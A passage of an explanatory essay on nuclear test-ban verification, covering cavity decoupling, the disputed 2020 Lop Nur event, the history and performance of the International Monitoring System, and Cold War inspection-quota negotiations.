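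Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, formally presented the theory to Soviet experts in Geneva late that year. Bethe later recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The Soviets had asked why a country that seriously wanted an agreement would spend time and money on ways to get around it. After several meetings they accepted the theory, but argued that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The British delegation then described several small TNT explosions set off in cavities that summer, which seemed to support the theory. The experts could not agree on any way to counter decoupling.

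The Soviet objection was understandable, but governments can't judge how well a monitoring system works without asking how someone might defeat it. In early 1958, a US panel chaired by Bethe judged that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. The panel's estimate did not account for a country trying to hide its tests, as Teller had complained.

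### How large the effect is

In March 1959, the same month that RAND issued Latter's paper, the Berkner Panel concluded that a cavity could probably reduce an explosion's apparent yield about tenfold, depending on the rock. Latter's estimate of the reduction was 30 times as large. The US government had both estimates, but nobody had tried the idea with a nuclear explosion.

The first substantial American experiment was Project Cowboy, a series of chemical explosions in salt cavities in March 1960. The results generally supported the theory but indicated a decoupling factor below 300. But chemical explosions were an imperfect guide to nuclear ones, and researchers relied on Cowboy when they wrongly predicted a weak signal from the Gnome nuclear test.

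In March 1963 Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, still told Congress that decoupling could weaken seismic signals by a factor of 200. He also testified that the monitoring system then under consideration could detect most tests in granite down to 1 kiloton. Multiplying the two figures implies that the Soviet Union could hide a 200-kiloton test, about 15 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but only if engineers could build a large enough cavity. According to the National Research Council, experts now generally agree that decoupling is impractical above 10 kilotons.

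The United States measured the effect in 1966 with a nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt dome. Salmon, an earlier 5.3-kiloton test set off in close contact with the salt, had left a cavity, and engineers set off Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton test, inside it. Because both explosions were in the same place, researchers could compare their signals without correcting for location. Just before the test they had calculated a decoupling factor of about 125, but they measured about 72, with an uncertainty of 8. Two researchers who re-examined the data in 1990 concluded that Sterling was nearly fully decoupled and that a larger cavity would not have raised the factor above about 70.

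People arguing about evasion have cited the figure of 70 ever since, often without the yield at which it was measured. Sterling showed that a factor of about 70 is possible for a 0.38-kiloton test in salt. The Council criticises the argument that a country could disguise a 70-kiloton explosion as a 1-kiloton one, and that the International Monitoring System (IMS) would then miss it. Both claims are wrong, because nobody could fully decouple 70 kilotons and the IMS would confidently detect an ordinary 1-kiloton explosion.

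A larger Soviet test had a much lower decoupling factor. In 1971 the Soviet Union set off a 64-kiloton explosion in a salt dome at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, and in 1976 it set off another, of 8 to 10 kilotons, in the cavity left by the first. The magnitudes were 6.06 and 4.06, so the second signal was 100 times smaller, though the yield was only about 6 to 8 times smaller. If the signal is proportional to the yield, the cavity accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the 1976 explosion, and news reports at the time said that it had promptly been identified as a decoupled nuclear test.

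The Azgir explosion was too powerful for its cavity and so only partly decoupled. It shows how quickly the benefit can shrink in such cases, and how poorly the calculations handled this. Even computer models adjusted to match Sterling gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, about four times the factor observed at distant stations. Two of the modellers subtitled a 1993 paper "Simulation is easy. Prediction is difficult!" The Azgir result does not show what factor a sufficiently large cavity would have given.

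Salt is also a favourable case. Hard rock is far more common, and the decoupling factors observed in it are about 20 to 40. These come from chemical explosions of a few pounds to about 10 tons, and it isn't clear how to convert them into factors for nuclear explosions. In 2012 the Council suggested that monitoring agencies assume a maximum of 40 for hard rock. It added that a country determined not to be caught would probably have to assume only 10 to 20. The two figures differ because each side has to prepare for the outcome that is worse for it.

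The table shows how each estimate would change the apparent size of a 1-kiloton explosion. The last column is only arithmetic, since most of the factors come from much smaller or larger explosions.

| Year | Estimate or experiment | Decoupling factor | Apparent yield of 1 kiloton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Latter's theory | Up to 300 | 3 tons |
| 1959 | Berkner Panel | About 10 | 100 tons |
| 1960 | Cowboy, chemical explosions in salt | Below 300 | More than 3 tons |
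| 1963 | Romney's testimony | 200 | 5 tons |
| 1966 | Sterling, 0.38 kilotons in salt | About 70 | 14 tons |
| 1976 | Azgir, 8 to 10 kilotons in salt, partly decoupled | 12 to 15 | 67 to 83 tons |
| 2012 | National Research Council, maximum for hard rock | 40 | 25 tons |

Decoupling also works less well on rapid vibrations, which a single decoupling factor doesn't show. In one calculation for a 10-kiloton explosion, the factor was about 70 for slow waves but only about 15 for waves that oscillate ten times a second. Rapid vibrations fade with distance, so this was of limited use when the United States monitored Soviet tests from far away. Modern stations closer to a test site often record up to 20 oscillations a second in regions where seismic waves travel well, so they can detect vibrations that the cavity reduces less.

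The evidence is still thin. The Council knew of only three nuclear explosions that were, or may have been, significantly decoupled, none of them in hard rock. The amount of decoupling in one, a small US test called Mill Yard in 1985, is uncertain. The Council found this lack of evidence surprising, since critics had cited decoupling for 50 years as one of the main obstacles to verifying a test ban. The United States had not considered nuclear experiments on decoupling important enough to fund, except at very small yields.

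### Whether a state could do it unseen

Project Dribble, the US programme to study decoupling with nuclear explosions, struggled even though it had no need for secrecy. Its planners wanted six explosions, some decoupled and some in close contact with the rock. Work stopped after exploratory drilling for lack of money. When it resumed in September 1962, the plan was to spend a year and $3.2 million on a cavity for a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 the project had spent more than that and had not begun to build the cavity. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign of how difficult a decoupled test is, although the shortage of money makes it hard to say how much of the delay was technical.

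Sterling avoided the problem by using the cavity that Salmon had left. This would be a poor option for a country trying to hide a test, because the explosion that makes the cavity has to be much larger than the one it conceals. Salmon was about 14 times as powerful as Sterling. It is also known where past explosions left usable cavities in salt, and so few earthquakes occur near those sites that any seismic event would attract attention. After the Soviet Union broke up, all the cavities suitable for fully decoupling a kiloton or more were outside Russia, in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan.

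A country that dug a new cavity would have to hide the digging and dispose of what it removed. Satellites might detect the equipment, the waste or a slight movement of the ground. Radioactive gas might also escape. An ordinary test melts the surrounding rock but a decoupled one does not, so the Council considers leaks far more likely. Methods for containing ordinary explosions are largely irrelevant to decoupled ones. After Mill Yard, clearing the air from the tunnel released a small amount of radioactive material into the atmosphere.

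The bomb might also be more powerful than expected, which would leave it only partly decoupled. This is a danger with new designs. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, mention a 1957 US safety test, Coulomb-C, that unexpectedly produced 500 tons and forced people to leave much of the surrounding area.

These risks add up because an evader has to avoid all of them. With eight independent ways to be discovered and a 90 percent chance of avoiding each, the chance of avoiding all eight would be only 43 percent. These numbers are invented, and real risks are not independent, since a country with good engineers and tight secrecy would do better on most of them at once. But the example shows why the Council put so much weight on the number of obstacles, even though a determined state could probably overcome any one of them.

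Sceptics of a test ban nevertheless have a good case that doesn't depend on a factor of 300. Sterling showed that decoupling works. A monitoring agency has to watch a whole country all the time, whereas an evader can choose where and when to test. Mining and energy companies already build large underground spaces, so excavation alone is weak evidence of a planned test. Some specialists, including Turnbull and Leith, have argued that states could use large cavities to hide tests well above a kiloton. And if the shortage of data prevents outsiders from calculating the effect reliably, they can't be sure that an experienced nuclear power hasn't learned to do it better.

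Turnbull also claimed that the Soviet Union had carried out nuclear explosions evasively in mines, one in 1972 on the Kola Peninsula and another in Ukraine on September 16, 1979. The Council replied that instruments detected both. The Kola explosion was a 2.1-kiloton blast that 47 stations recorded at magnitude 4.6, far too strong for a decoupled test. The Ukrainian explosion yielded about 0.3 kilotons and registered magnitude 3.3. Its signal was roughly three times weaker than it would have been in hard rock, but the soft rock of the coal mine can explain that.

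The Ukrainian case supports the sceptics more than the Council suggests. A Norwegian array recorded the explosion in 1979, but *The New York Times* did not report it until 1992, and two seismologists published an analysis of the signal in 1993. A recording is of little use for verifying a treaty if nobody recognises what it shows. Much the same had happened with the first Soviet underground test in 1961. Both cases predate modern regional networks, and the two seismologists judged that the array operating in northern Europe by 1993 would have recorded the explosion much better.

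The main reply to the sceptics is that instruments have improved. The Council concluded that countries of concern to the United States could not credibly decouple tests of 1 to 10 kilotons by a factor of 50 to 100, and that existing monitoring would probably detect an attempt. At Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, the IMS can detect an explosion of about 15 tons, the apparent size of a 1-kiloton test decoupled by a factor of 70. In northeast China, seismologists have detected chemical explosions of one or two tons from about 300 km away. An evader would also have to allow for future advances, because analysts can re-examine old recordings with better methods.

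Some other proposed ways to hide a test are already outdated. About 40 years before the Council's report, someone suggested setting off a series of explosions to imitate an earthquake's waves. This might have fooled analysts who compared only two kinds of wave, as the surface-wave method did, but it does not work against digital instruments that record a broad range of frequencies. Hiding a test among mining blasts also has drawbacks. A single sudden explosion tends to stand out from the sequence of small charges in a typical mining blast, and mines that often produce large signals are among the places seismologists know best.

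These replies are convincing for tests of a kiloton or more near good stations, but weaker for tests of a few hundred tons or less, especially by a country with long experience and a remote site. Much of the disagreement is then about how much such a small test would matter.

### What a hidden test would be worth

US advisers disagreed about the value of small tests from the beginning. Bethe's 1958 panel concluded that a ban would carry little risk for the United States and that continued testing would erode its technical lead. In 1962 another panel, headed by Paul Nitze of the Defense Department, examined a draft comprehensive treaty. It estimated that monitors would detect explosions in tuff down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons. Nitze said that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of nuclear weapons below that threshold, where it would not need a cavity to hide its tests.

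The Council's 2012 report linked the value of a test to its yield. According to the summary in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and with simple, low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, a country could also improve some weapon designs and test compact ones. These gains would be useful but smaller than those from unrestricted testing. A new weapon might also need several tests, each risking discovery.

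The value of a test also depends on what a country already knows. China had carried out 45 acknowledged nuclear tests by 1996, compared with 1,054 for the United States and 715 for the Soviet Union. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, adds that China's measuring instruments were inferior. One more test would therefore probably teach China more than it would teach the United States. This gives China a motive to test in secret, which is only weak evidence that it did.

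### The event of June 22, 2020

On February 6, 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its activities and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The State Department had raised concerns about Chinese testing since 2019, but Liang describes this as its first direct accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

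On the day of the accusation, the CTBT's organisation (CTBTO, 2026) said the IMS could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Its head, Robert Floyd, added that the system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the alleged time, and that later analysis had not changed this finding.

On February 17, US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave more details, saying that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. The station is about 450 miles (720 km) from Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). The same day, the CTBTO (2026) said in a second statement that the IMS had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below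 500 tonnes, and the organisation could not confidently determine their cause from its data alone.

The two statements from Vienna can both be true, because the system may have detected the two events without being able to identify them. But the statements sound contradictory, and Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, found it unclear why the second differed from the first. The first statement would have been clearer if it had mentioned the events.

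Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that watches for nuclear tests, gave a similarly cautious assessment. It found that the event's P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as they often are in explosions. But a natural earthquake can look the same, particularly when the evidence comes from a single station. NORSAR could not confirm or refute the US claim, or determine the event's exact location. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told Brumfiel that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence".

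Other public evidence did little to settle the matter. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. They noted that the site is large and that a test in a tunnel might leave nothing visible. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake on the day of the alleged test was about 200 km away and unlikely to be related. Osugi reports that by March 2026 nobody had announced a detection of radioactive material, which would have been direct evidence of a nuclear explosion.

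In August, SWP took the American claim more seriously, though it still called the evidence inconclusive. It placed the event beneath the test site and argued that the signal matched neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining explosion. It interpreted the second event as the collapse of the cavity after a decoupled test.

That is possible, but the published locations do not support it well. The coordinates in the CTBTO's second statement put the two events roughly 60 km apart, whereas a cavity would collapse where the explosion took place. Osugi adds that both locations are well over 100 km from the test site. The locations are too uncertain, however, to rule out a common source.

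The size of the alleged test is even less certain. Osugi reports NORSAR's estimate as 3 to 15 tonnes for an explosion without decoupling, while SWP gives a State Department figure of 10 tons. Dando suggested perhaps tens of tons. The Council's formulas for small explosions give about 20 tons for magnitude 2.75 in a geologically stable region and about 50 tons in an active one. The true yield also depends on the decoupling factor, if there was any decoupling. SWP multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons. The same factors applied to NORSAR's range give 60 to 600 tonnes.

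SWP treats a decoupling factor of 20 to 40 as the minimum, whereas the Council proposed 40 as the maximum to assume for hard rock. The Council found no salt at Lop Nur thick enough for decoupled testing, although Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the site suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. According to Liang, China's past tests at the site were in granite and other types of rock. The lower factors for hard rock are therefore more appropriate than Sterling's 70.

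SWP then argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons is strong evidence of a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But this yield estimate assumes that the explosion was decoupled, which is part of what the argument needs to prove. Without that assumption, the signal is small enough to have come from an ordinary chemical explosion. In October 2023 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). That is close to the top of NORSAR's range.

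The US government may have better evidence than it has published. Yeaw declined to say whether it had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. United24 Media cites a March 9 *Washington Post* report that US intelligence agencies believe China carried out a series of very low-yield tests at Lop Nur in recent years. According to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that the US and China had been holding quiet talks about China's nuclear arsenal amid American doubts about its compliance. Unpublished evidence might justify the US government's confidence, but outsiders can't check it. The public evidence makes an explosion plausible, but it shows neither a nuclear explosion nor a cavity.

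If the CTBT were in force, the United States could ask China for clarification through the treaty organisation or request an on-site inspection. China could also report large chemical explosions in advance to avoid suspicion. An inspection in 2026 would have to look for traces of an event almost six years old, so these procedures would have been much more useful in 2020.

On September 30, 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada site to improve the detection of decoupled explosions. It explicitly linked the experiment to the alleged Chinese test. Its researchers measured ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and sampled tracers that stood in for escaping radioactive material. The 2023 explosion took place in the same tunnel. It was part of a series for which Los Alamos National Laboratory listed two more experiments, in 2026 and 2027. The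 laboratory expected the size and shape of the underground chamber to affect what the sensors recorded in each experiment.

NNSA's announcement did not include the size of the explosion or any results. The measurements could help fill the gap in data that the Council described in 2012, particularly on signals other than seismic waves. They will be less useful for deciding what happened in 2020. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from chemical to nuclear explosions and from Nevada's rock to China's, and then compare the result with a weak signal that NORSAR could study at only one station.

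## How the International Monitoring System was built and what it detects

The International Monitoring System, which recorded the two small events in western China in 2020, is the second worldwide network scientists have designed to detect nuclear tests. Experts agreed on the first in Geneva in 1958, but governments never built it. An international group of seismologists spent twenty years preparing for the second, which has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the treaty it serves is not in force, so governments can't yet use the system in full.

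### The network of 1958

The Conference of Experts ran from July 1 to August 21, 1958. The Soviet delegation first proposed 100 to 110 monitoring stations, or "control posts", spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the atmosphere. The Soviets thought existing earthquake stations could detect underground tests. Western delegates disagreed, but the Soviets would not accept the 650 stations that two American physicists had calculated were needed. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships to detect tests in the air and at sea. About 60 of the posts would be on islands.

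Richards and Zavales write that Penney expected this network to detect and identify 90 percent of seismic events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, about 20 events a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's design but did not agree on what would trigger an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to one, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with every member holding a veto.

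The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of the conference. President Eisenhower had described such studies as "necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. The Soviets took this to mean that a ban would follow and the technical talks were a formality, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a ban was feasible. The experts agreed on a network in seven weeks, but their governments never concluded the comprehensive ban it was meant to monitor.

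### The Group of Scientific Experts

Over the next fifteen years, governments sent experts to Geneva for occasional meetings. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that after one of these, in July 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that such meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. On July 22, 1976, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the main negotiating forum in Geneva, created the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the communications between them and the centres that would analyse their data. The Group held its last meeting in August 1996.

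Slow communications limited what the Group could plan at first. Analysts read paper seismograms by eye, and national centres sent the results by telex over the world weather services' network. Telex carried about 80 bits a second, far too little for full recordings. The Group therefore divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, including its arrival time and strength, which every station would report routinely. Level II was mainly the recordings themselves, which stations would send only on request, for events of particular interest.

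In 1984 the Group held its first worldwide technical test, using only Level I data. The test showed how countries could pool their readings through the weather network for experimental centres to analyse, but the analysts there could not examine the original signals.

The second test, in 1991, added full recordings and faster links. Four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area, processed the data. According to a report to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum's name by then, the main purpose was to test methods for extracting data quickly, sending them to the centres and returning the results. The Group considered the test unprecedented in many ways because of its complicated communication links and how quickly the centres produced daily bulletins. The links carried about 3.1 megabytes a day. The Group then dropped the idea of several equal centres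 and chose a single one.

The third test was essentially a prototype of the final system. It began on January 1, 1995, with one data centre in Arlington, Virginia, and a planned network of 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations. More than 50 countries took part. Ringdal (1996) reported that the first year had confirmed the basic design of a single centre with about 50 primary and 100 to 150 auxiliary stations. The system had to handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system. Over five years the prototype centre listed 99,212 events in its reviewed bulletins, or about 53 a day. North and Stead date the end of the test to February 20, 2000, when a new centre in Vienna took over. By then the prototype had received data from more than 200 facilities, including some non-seismic ones.

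The CTBT opened for signature on September 24, 1996, when the prototype had been running for almost 21 months. Unlike in 1963, a working model of the network existed before the treaty did. The Group had started work two decades earlier, when no treaty was close to completion. Its tests showed that the network could collect and sort data every day, but most of the signals unavoidably came from natural earthquakes, so analysts got much less practice with nuclear explosions.

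### The system adopted in 1996

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. They use four technologies. The counts in the table come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A certified facility has met all the technical requirements.

| Type of facility | What it detects or does | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 50 | 45 |
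| Auxiliary seismic | The same vibrations, to refine the analysis | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the atmosphere too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, radioactive gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | Analyse samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

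Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations detect the energy of an explosion and help locate it, while radionuclide stations can show whether it was nuclear. The most useful evidence from an underground test is usually radioactive xenon, a gas that barely reacts with other substances and can escape through cracks in the rock. But the air always contains some radioactive xenon, in varying amounts, so analysts have to rule out other sources.

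The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna almost immediately, by satellite, mobile networks, the internet or cable. Software there groups signals that seem to come from the same event and estimates where and when it happened. Analysts then check the results and publish a Reviewed Event Bulletin, which includes only events with data from at least three stations. In 2025 member states' experts approved a machine-learning program called NET-VISA to produce the list of events that the analysts review.

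Member states receive the raw data as well as the bulletins and make their own assessments. The data centre does not decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. The system now transmits about 36 gigabytes a day, more than 10,000 times the daily volume of the 1991 test.

The CTBTO certified the first facilities in 2000 and the 300th in 2019, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, which describes the remaining sites as the hardest, for logistical and political reasons. It has since certified about one a year. The latest known addition is an infrasound station in Antarctica, certified on October 5, 2026, which would bring the total to 308. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026) reports that the installers crossed the Drake Passage in a sailing boat. They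 designed the station to run on solar power and batteries and to use half the power of other stations, though it must be online at least 98 percent of the time.

Certification doesn't guarantee that a station is working. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified by the end of 2025, but one at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, had a damaged undersea cable. The CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* (2026) announced that the network had achieved full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time after the repair in 2026. Much of the network's other equipment is ageing. In 2025 the CTBTO was working on or had finished 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment at certified facilities. Host countries must pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations, which some developing countries have struggled to do.

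The CTBTO (2025) reports a 2025 budget of $139.31 million and a total budget of about $3.15 billion since 1997. The total averages roughly $108 million a year and covers the whole organisation, not only the sensors. Member states have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027 without allowing for inflation, as the first generation of equipment is wearing out.

### Design goal and performance

In 1996, negotiators expected the finished system to detect explosions of about 1 kiloton. It detected a smaller one in October 2006, when it was little more than half built. About 180 stations were ready, and 22 of them recorded a North Korean test. *Tremendous progress in the build-up of the CTBT's verification regime*, a 2009 CTBTO fact sheet, puts the test at 0.5 kilotons. The CTBTO's current detection threshold is about 500 tonnes, half the original goal.

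The fact sheet attributes the improvement to faster computers, better software and more accurate models of how waves travel through the Earth, as well as to more stations. When the negotiators committed to detecting radioactive gases in the 1990s, the equipment was still at an early experimental stage. It matured while the organisation was building the rest of the network.

The CTBTO has an interest in describing its system favourably, but the 2006 test is good evidence of what the system can detect because the explosion was small and the network was incomplete. The fact sheet also quotes Tibor Tóth, then head of the organisation, as saying that "no nuclear test of military significance can go unnoticed". This broader claim is weaker because instruments can't establish it while governments disagree about which tests are militarily significant.

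### North Korea's tests as field trials

North Korea is the only country known to have tested nuclear weapons since the first stations were certified, so its tests provide the best public record of how the system performs.

The table covers the first three tests and the last. The location area is the region where analysts estimated the explosion took place. The yields in the final column are rough because they come from the Kazakhstan and Nevada formulas given earlier, and the North Korean site has different geology.

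| Test | Magnitude | Stations that recorded it | Location area | Calculated yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | 880 km² | 0.3 to 1.2 kt |
| May 25, 2009 | 4.52 | 61 | 265 km² | 1.2 to 4.2 kt |
| February 12, 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | 181 km² | 4 to 14 kt |
| September 3, 2017 | 5.8 | 134 | 109 km² | 63 to 215 kt |

The station counts and areas come from the CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) and, for the last test, from the CTBTO (2017). The magnitudes of the first three tests come from the Arms Control Association, a US policy organisation. The system also detected tests in January and September 2016. NK News' *Updated analysis says N. Korean test 4.85 on Richter scale* (2016) gives the January test a magnitude of 4.85, which suggests a yield of roughly 3 to 12 kilotons. The September test took place very close to the January one.

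The yield of the 2017 explosion is especially uncertain. NORSAR's *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017) estimates it at 120 kilotons, based on the magnitude of 5.8 in the table. KGOU (2017), a US radio station, reported independent estimates of 120 to 160 kilotons and a CTBTO range of 100 to 600. The US Geological Survey put the magnitude closer to 6.3. In the usual formula, that half-unit difference changes the yield more than fourfold.

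Location improved much more clearly. The estimated area shrank from the equivalent of a circle about 33 km across to one about 12 km across. Even the first area was within the treaty's limit of 1,000 square kilometres for an inspection. Further improvement would be difficult because few of the system's stations are near the test site.

The explosions were also getting larger, so these figures do not show how much of the progress came from adding stations. Between 2006 and 2009 the number of working seismic stations rose by about a third, from 99 to 130, but the number that recorded that year's test nearly tripled. The 2009 signal was about 2.6 times as strong as the 2006 signal, which probably explains much of the increase. The CTBTO attributes the growing number of detections to both causes.

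The system also worked quickly. In 2013 member states had data on North Korea's nuclear test before the country announced it. The reviewed bulletin came out about 38 hours after the test, more than a day before the treaty's deadline.

Evidence that the explosions were nuclear has been slower and less reliable. Two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife, Canada, 7,500 km away, detected as few as 300 atoms of radioactive xenon. The timing matched calculations of where the wind would carry gas from the test site, and analysts ruled out other known sources. The network had 10 systems for detecting such gases at the time and 22 by April 2009, but it detected no xenon from the larger test the following month. After the 2013 test, stations in Japan and Russia took about 55 days to detect the gas. More detectors evidently make little difference if the gas stays underground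 or escapes too slowly.

An explosion's size can sometimes also be evidence that it was nuclear. Thorne Lay told Science News that setting up a chemical explosion above magnitude 6 would be very difficult. North Korea's 2017 test was close to that level, but its first three tests were far below it.

North Korea was not trying to hide these explosions. It announced its intention to test six days before the first one, and it used the same site every time. The explosions were therefore good trials of the system's speed and precision, but they provide little evidence of whether it would detect a small, muffled explosion at an unfamiliar site.

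### A working tool without a working regime

The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve doubts about a suspicious event. Inspectors could look for escaping gas, disturbed ground and other traces that distant stations can't detect. But a state can request an inspection only once the treaty is in force, and the organisation's Executive Council, which does not yet exist, would have to approve it.

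The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named countries have all ratified it. *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, a CTBTO release carried by Scoop, reports that 187 countries had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, but nine of the 44 had not. The Arms Control Association had counted eight after the 2013 test, and the number rose because Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. North Korea is also among the nine, so inspectors cannot gain the right to visit its test site unless it ratifies the treaty.

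In the meantime the organisation practises with mock inspections. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes one in Namibia from October 10 to November 20, 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. It was the first full exercise since one in Jordan in 2014. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that teams searched about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted, at a cost of 150 million Namibian dollars. Such an exercise can expose faulty equipment and poor procedures. Because Namibia had invited the inspectors, it is a weaker test of how they would manage in a country with something to hide.

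Besides a monitoring system, a verification regime needs rules that bind the countries concerned, a right to seek more evidence and a body that can act on it. When North Korea conducted a nuclear test in 2009, the system detected the explosion and narrowed its location to 265 square kilometres, but found no radioactive gas. An inspection might have proved that the explosion was nuclear, but nobody had the authority to order one. This mattered little because North Korea had announced the test, but it matters far more when a country denies the accusation, as China has over the event near Lop Nur.

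Governments had a design for a monitoring network in 1958, but they had no treaty and did not build it. After 1996 they spent about $3 billion on the International Monitoring System, although the treaty it was meant to verify had not taken effect. The system has been useful because every member state can see the data instead of relying on what the major powers choose to release. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025) reports that fewer than a dozen nuclear tests have been detected since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. The network may have helped to discourage testing, but the major nuclear powers had their own reasons to stop, so the count alone can't show whether the network contributed.

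Detection can also lead to action outside the treaty. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2013, members of the UN Security Council called the test a grave violation of three earlier resolutions. The system detected all three tests that North Korea carried out over the next five years.

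## Who decides when verification is good enough

The International Monitoring System gives governments data, but they have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept. American and Soviet leaders faced that decision before the system existed. In 1963 they could not agree on how many inspections a complete test ban needed, and in the 1980s they argued over whether Soviet tests had exceeded 150 kilotons. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In each dispute the instruments limited what people could reasonably claim but did not settle the matter.

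### Seven inspections or three

In 1959 Western negotiators wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviets insisted that the number of inspections was a political question. The United States moved toward the Soviet view in February 1960, when it accepted a yearly quota. According to Richards and Zavales, it proposed to inspect a share, probably 30 percent, of the events that seismologists could not identify. The United States thought this would deter cheating and expected it to mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. By early 1961 the Soviets were offering three.

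The two governments also disagreed about what inspections were for. The Americans thought a promise to disarm meant little without controls, while the Soviets thought inspecting a country that had not yet agreed to disarm was close to spying. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, sees little reason to doubt that both sides were sincere.

Better seismology narrowed the gap between the number of inspections the United States demanded and the number the Soviet Union would accept. In 1959 Carl Romney, the US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions. Later research put the number at about zero. By August 1962 new data suggested that only 10 to 15 Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections,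 then to seven, a figure *Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes 2021) also gives, while Khrushchev stayed at two or three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI verification, calls each side's final number "a political judgment about how much residual uncertainty its government should accept". These figures are easily confused with those from talks about sealed automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory, where the Americans wanted at least seven stations and the Soviets would accept three.

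If the United States had kept its 1960 rule of inspecting 30 percent of unidentified events, 10 to 15 events would have required only three to five inspections, close to the Soviet offer. The comparison is imperfect because the Americans had dropped the magnitude 4.75 limit by 1962, so smaller events, which are more numerous, would also have counted.

Seven inspections were still clearly better than three. Suppose there are 12 unidentified events in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections give them a 25 percent chance of visiting the right one, and seven give them 58 percent. If four of the 12 are secret tests, the chances of visiting at least one rise to about 75 and 99 percent. But this arithmetic can't show what risk of discovery would deter a government, because that depends on how much the government wants to test and what would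 happen if it were caught.

Even agreement on the number of inspections might not have produced a treaty, because a complete ban apparently lacked enough support in the US Senate. On July 2, 1963, Khrushchev accepted a ban that avoided the argument over inspections by leaving out underground tests, which would have required them. Within a month the governments had a treaty that did not mention verification. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on the condition that extensive underground testing continued.

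### The dispute over Soviet yields

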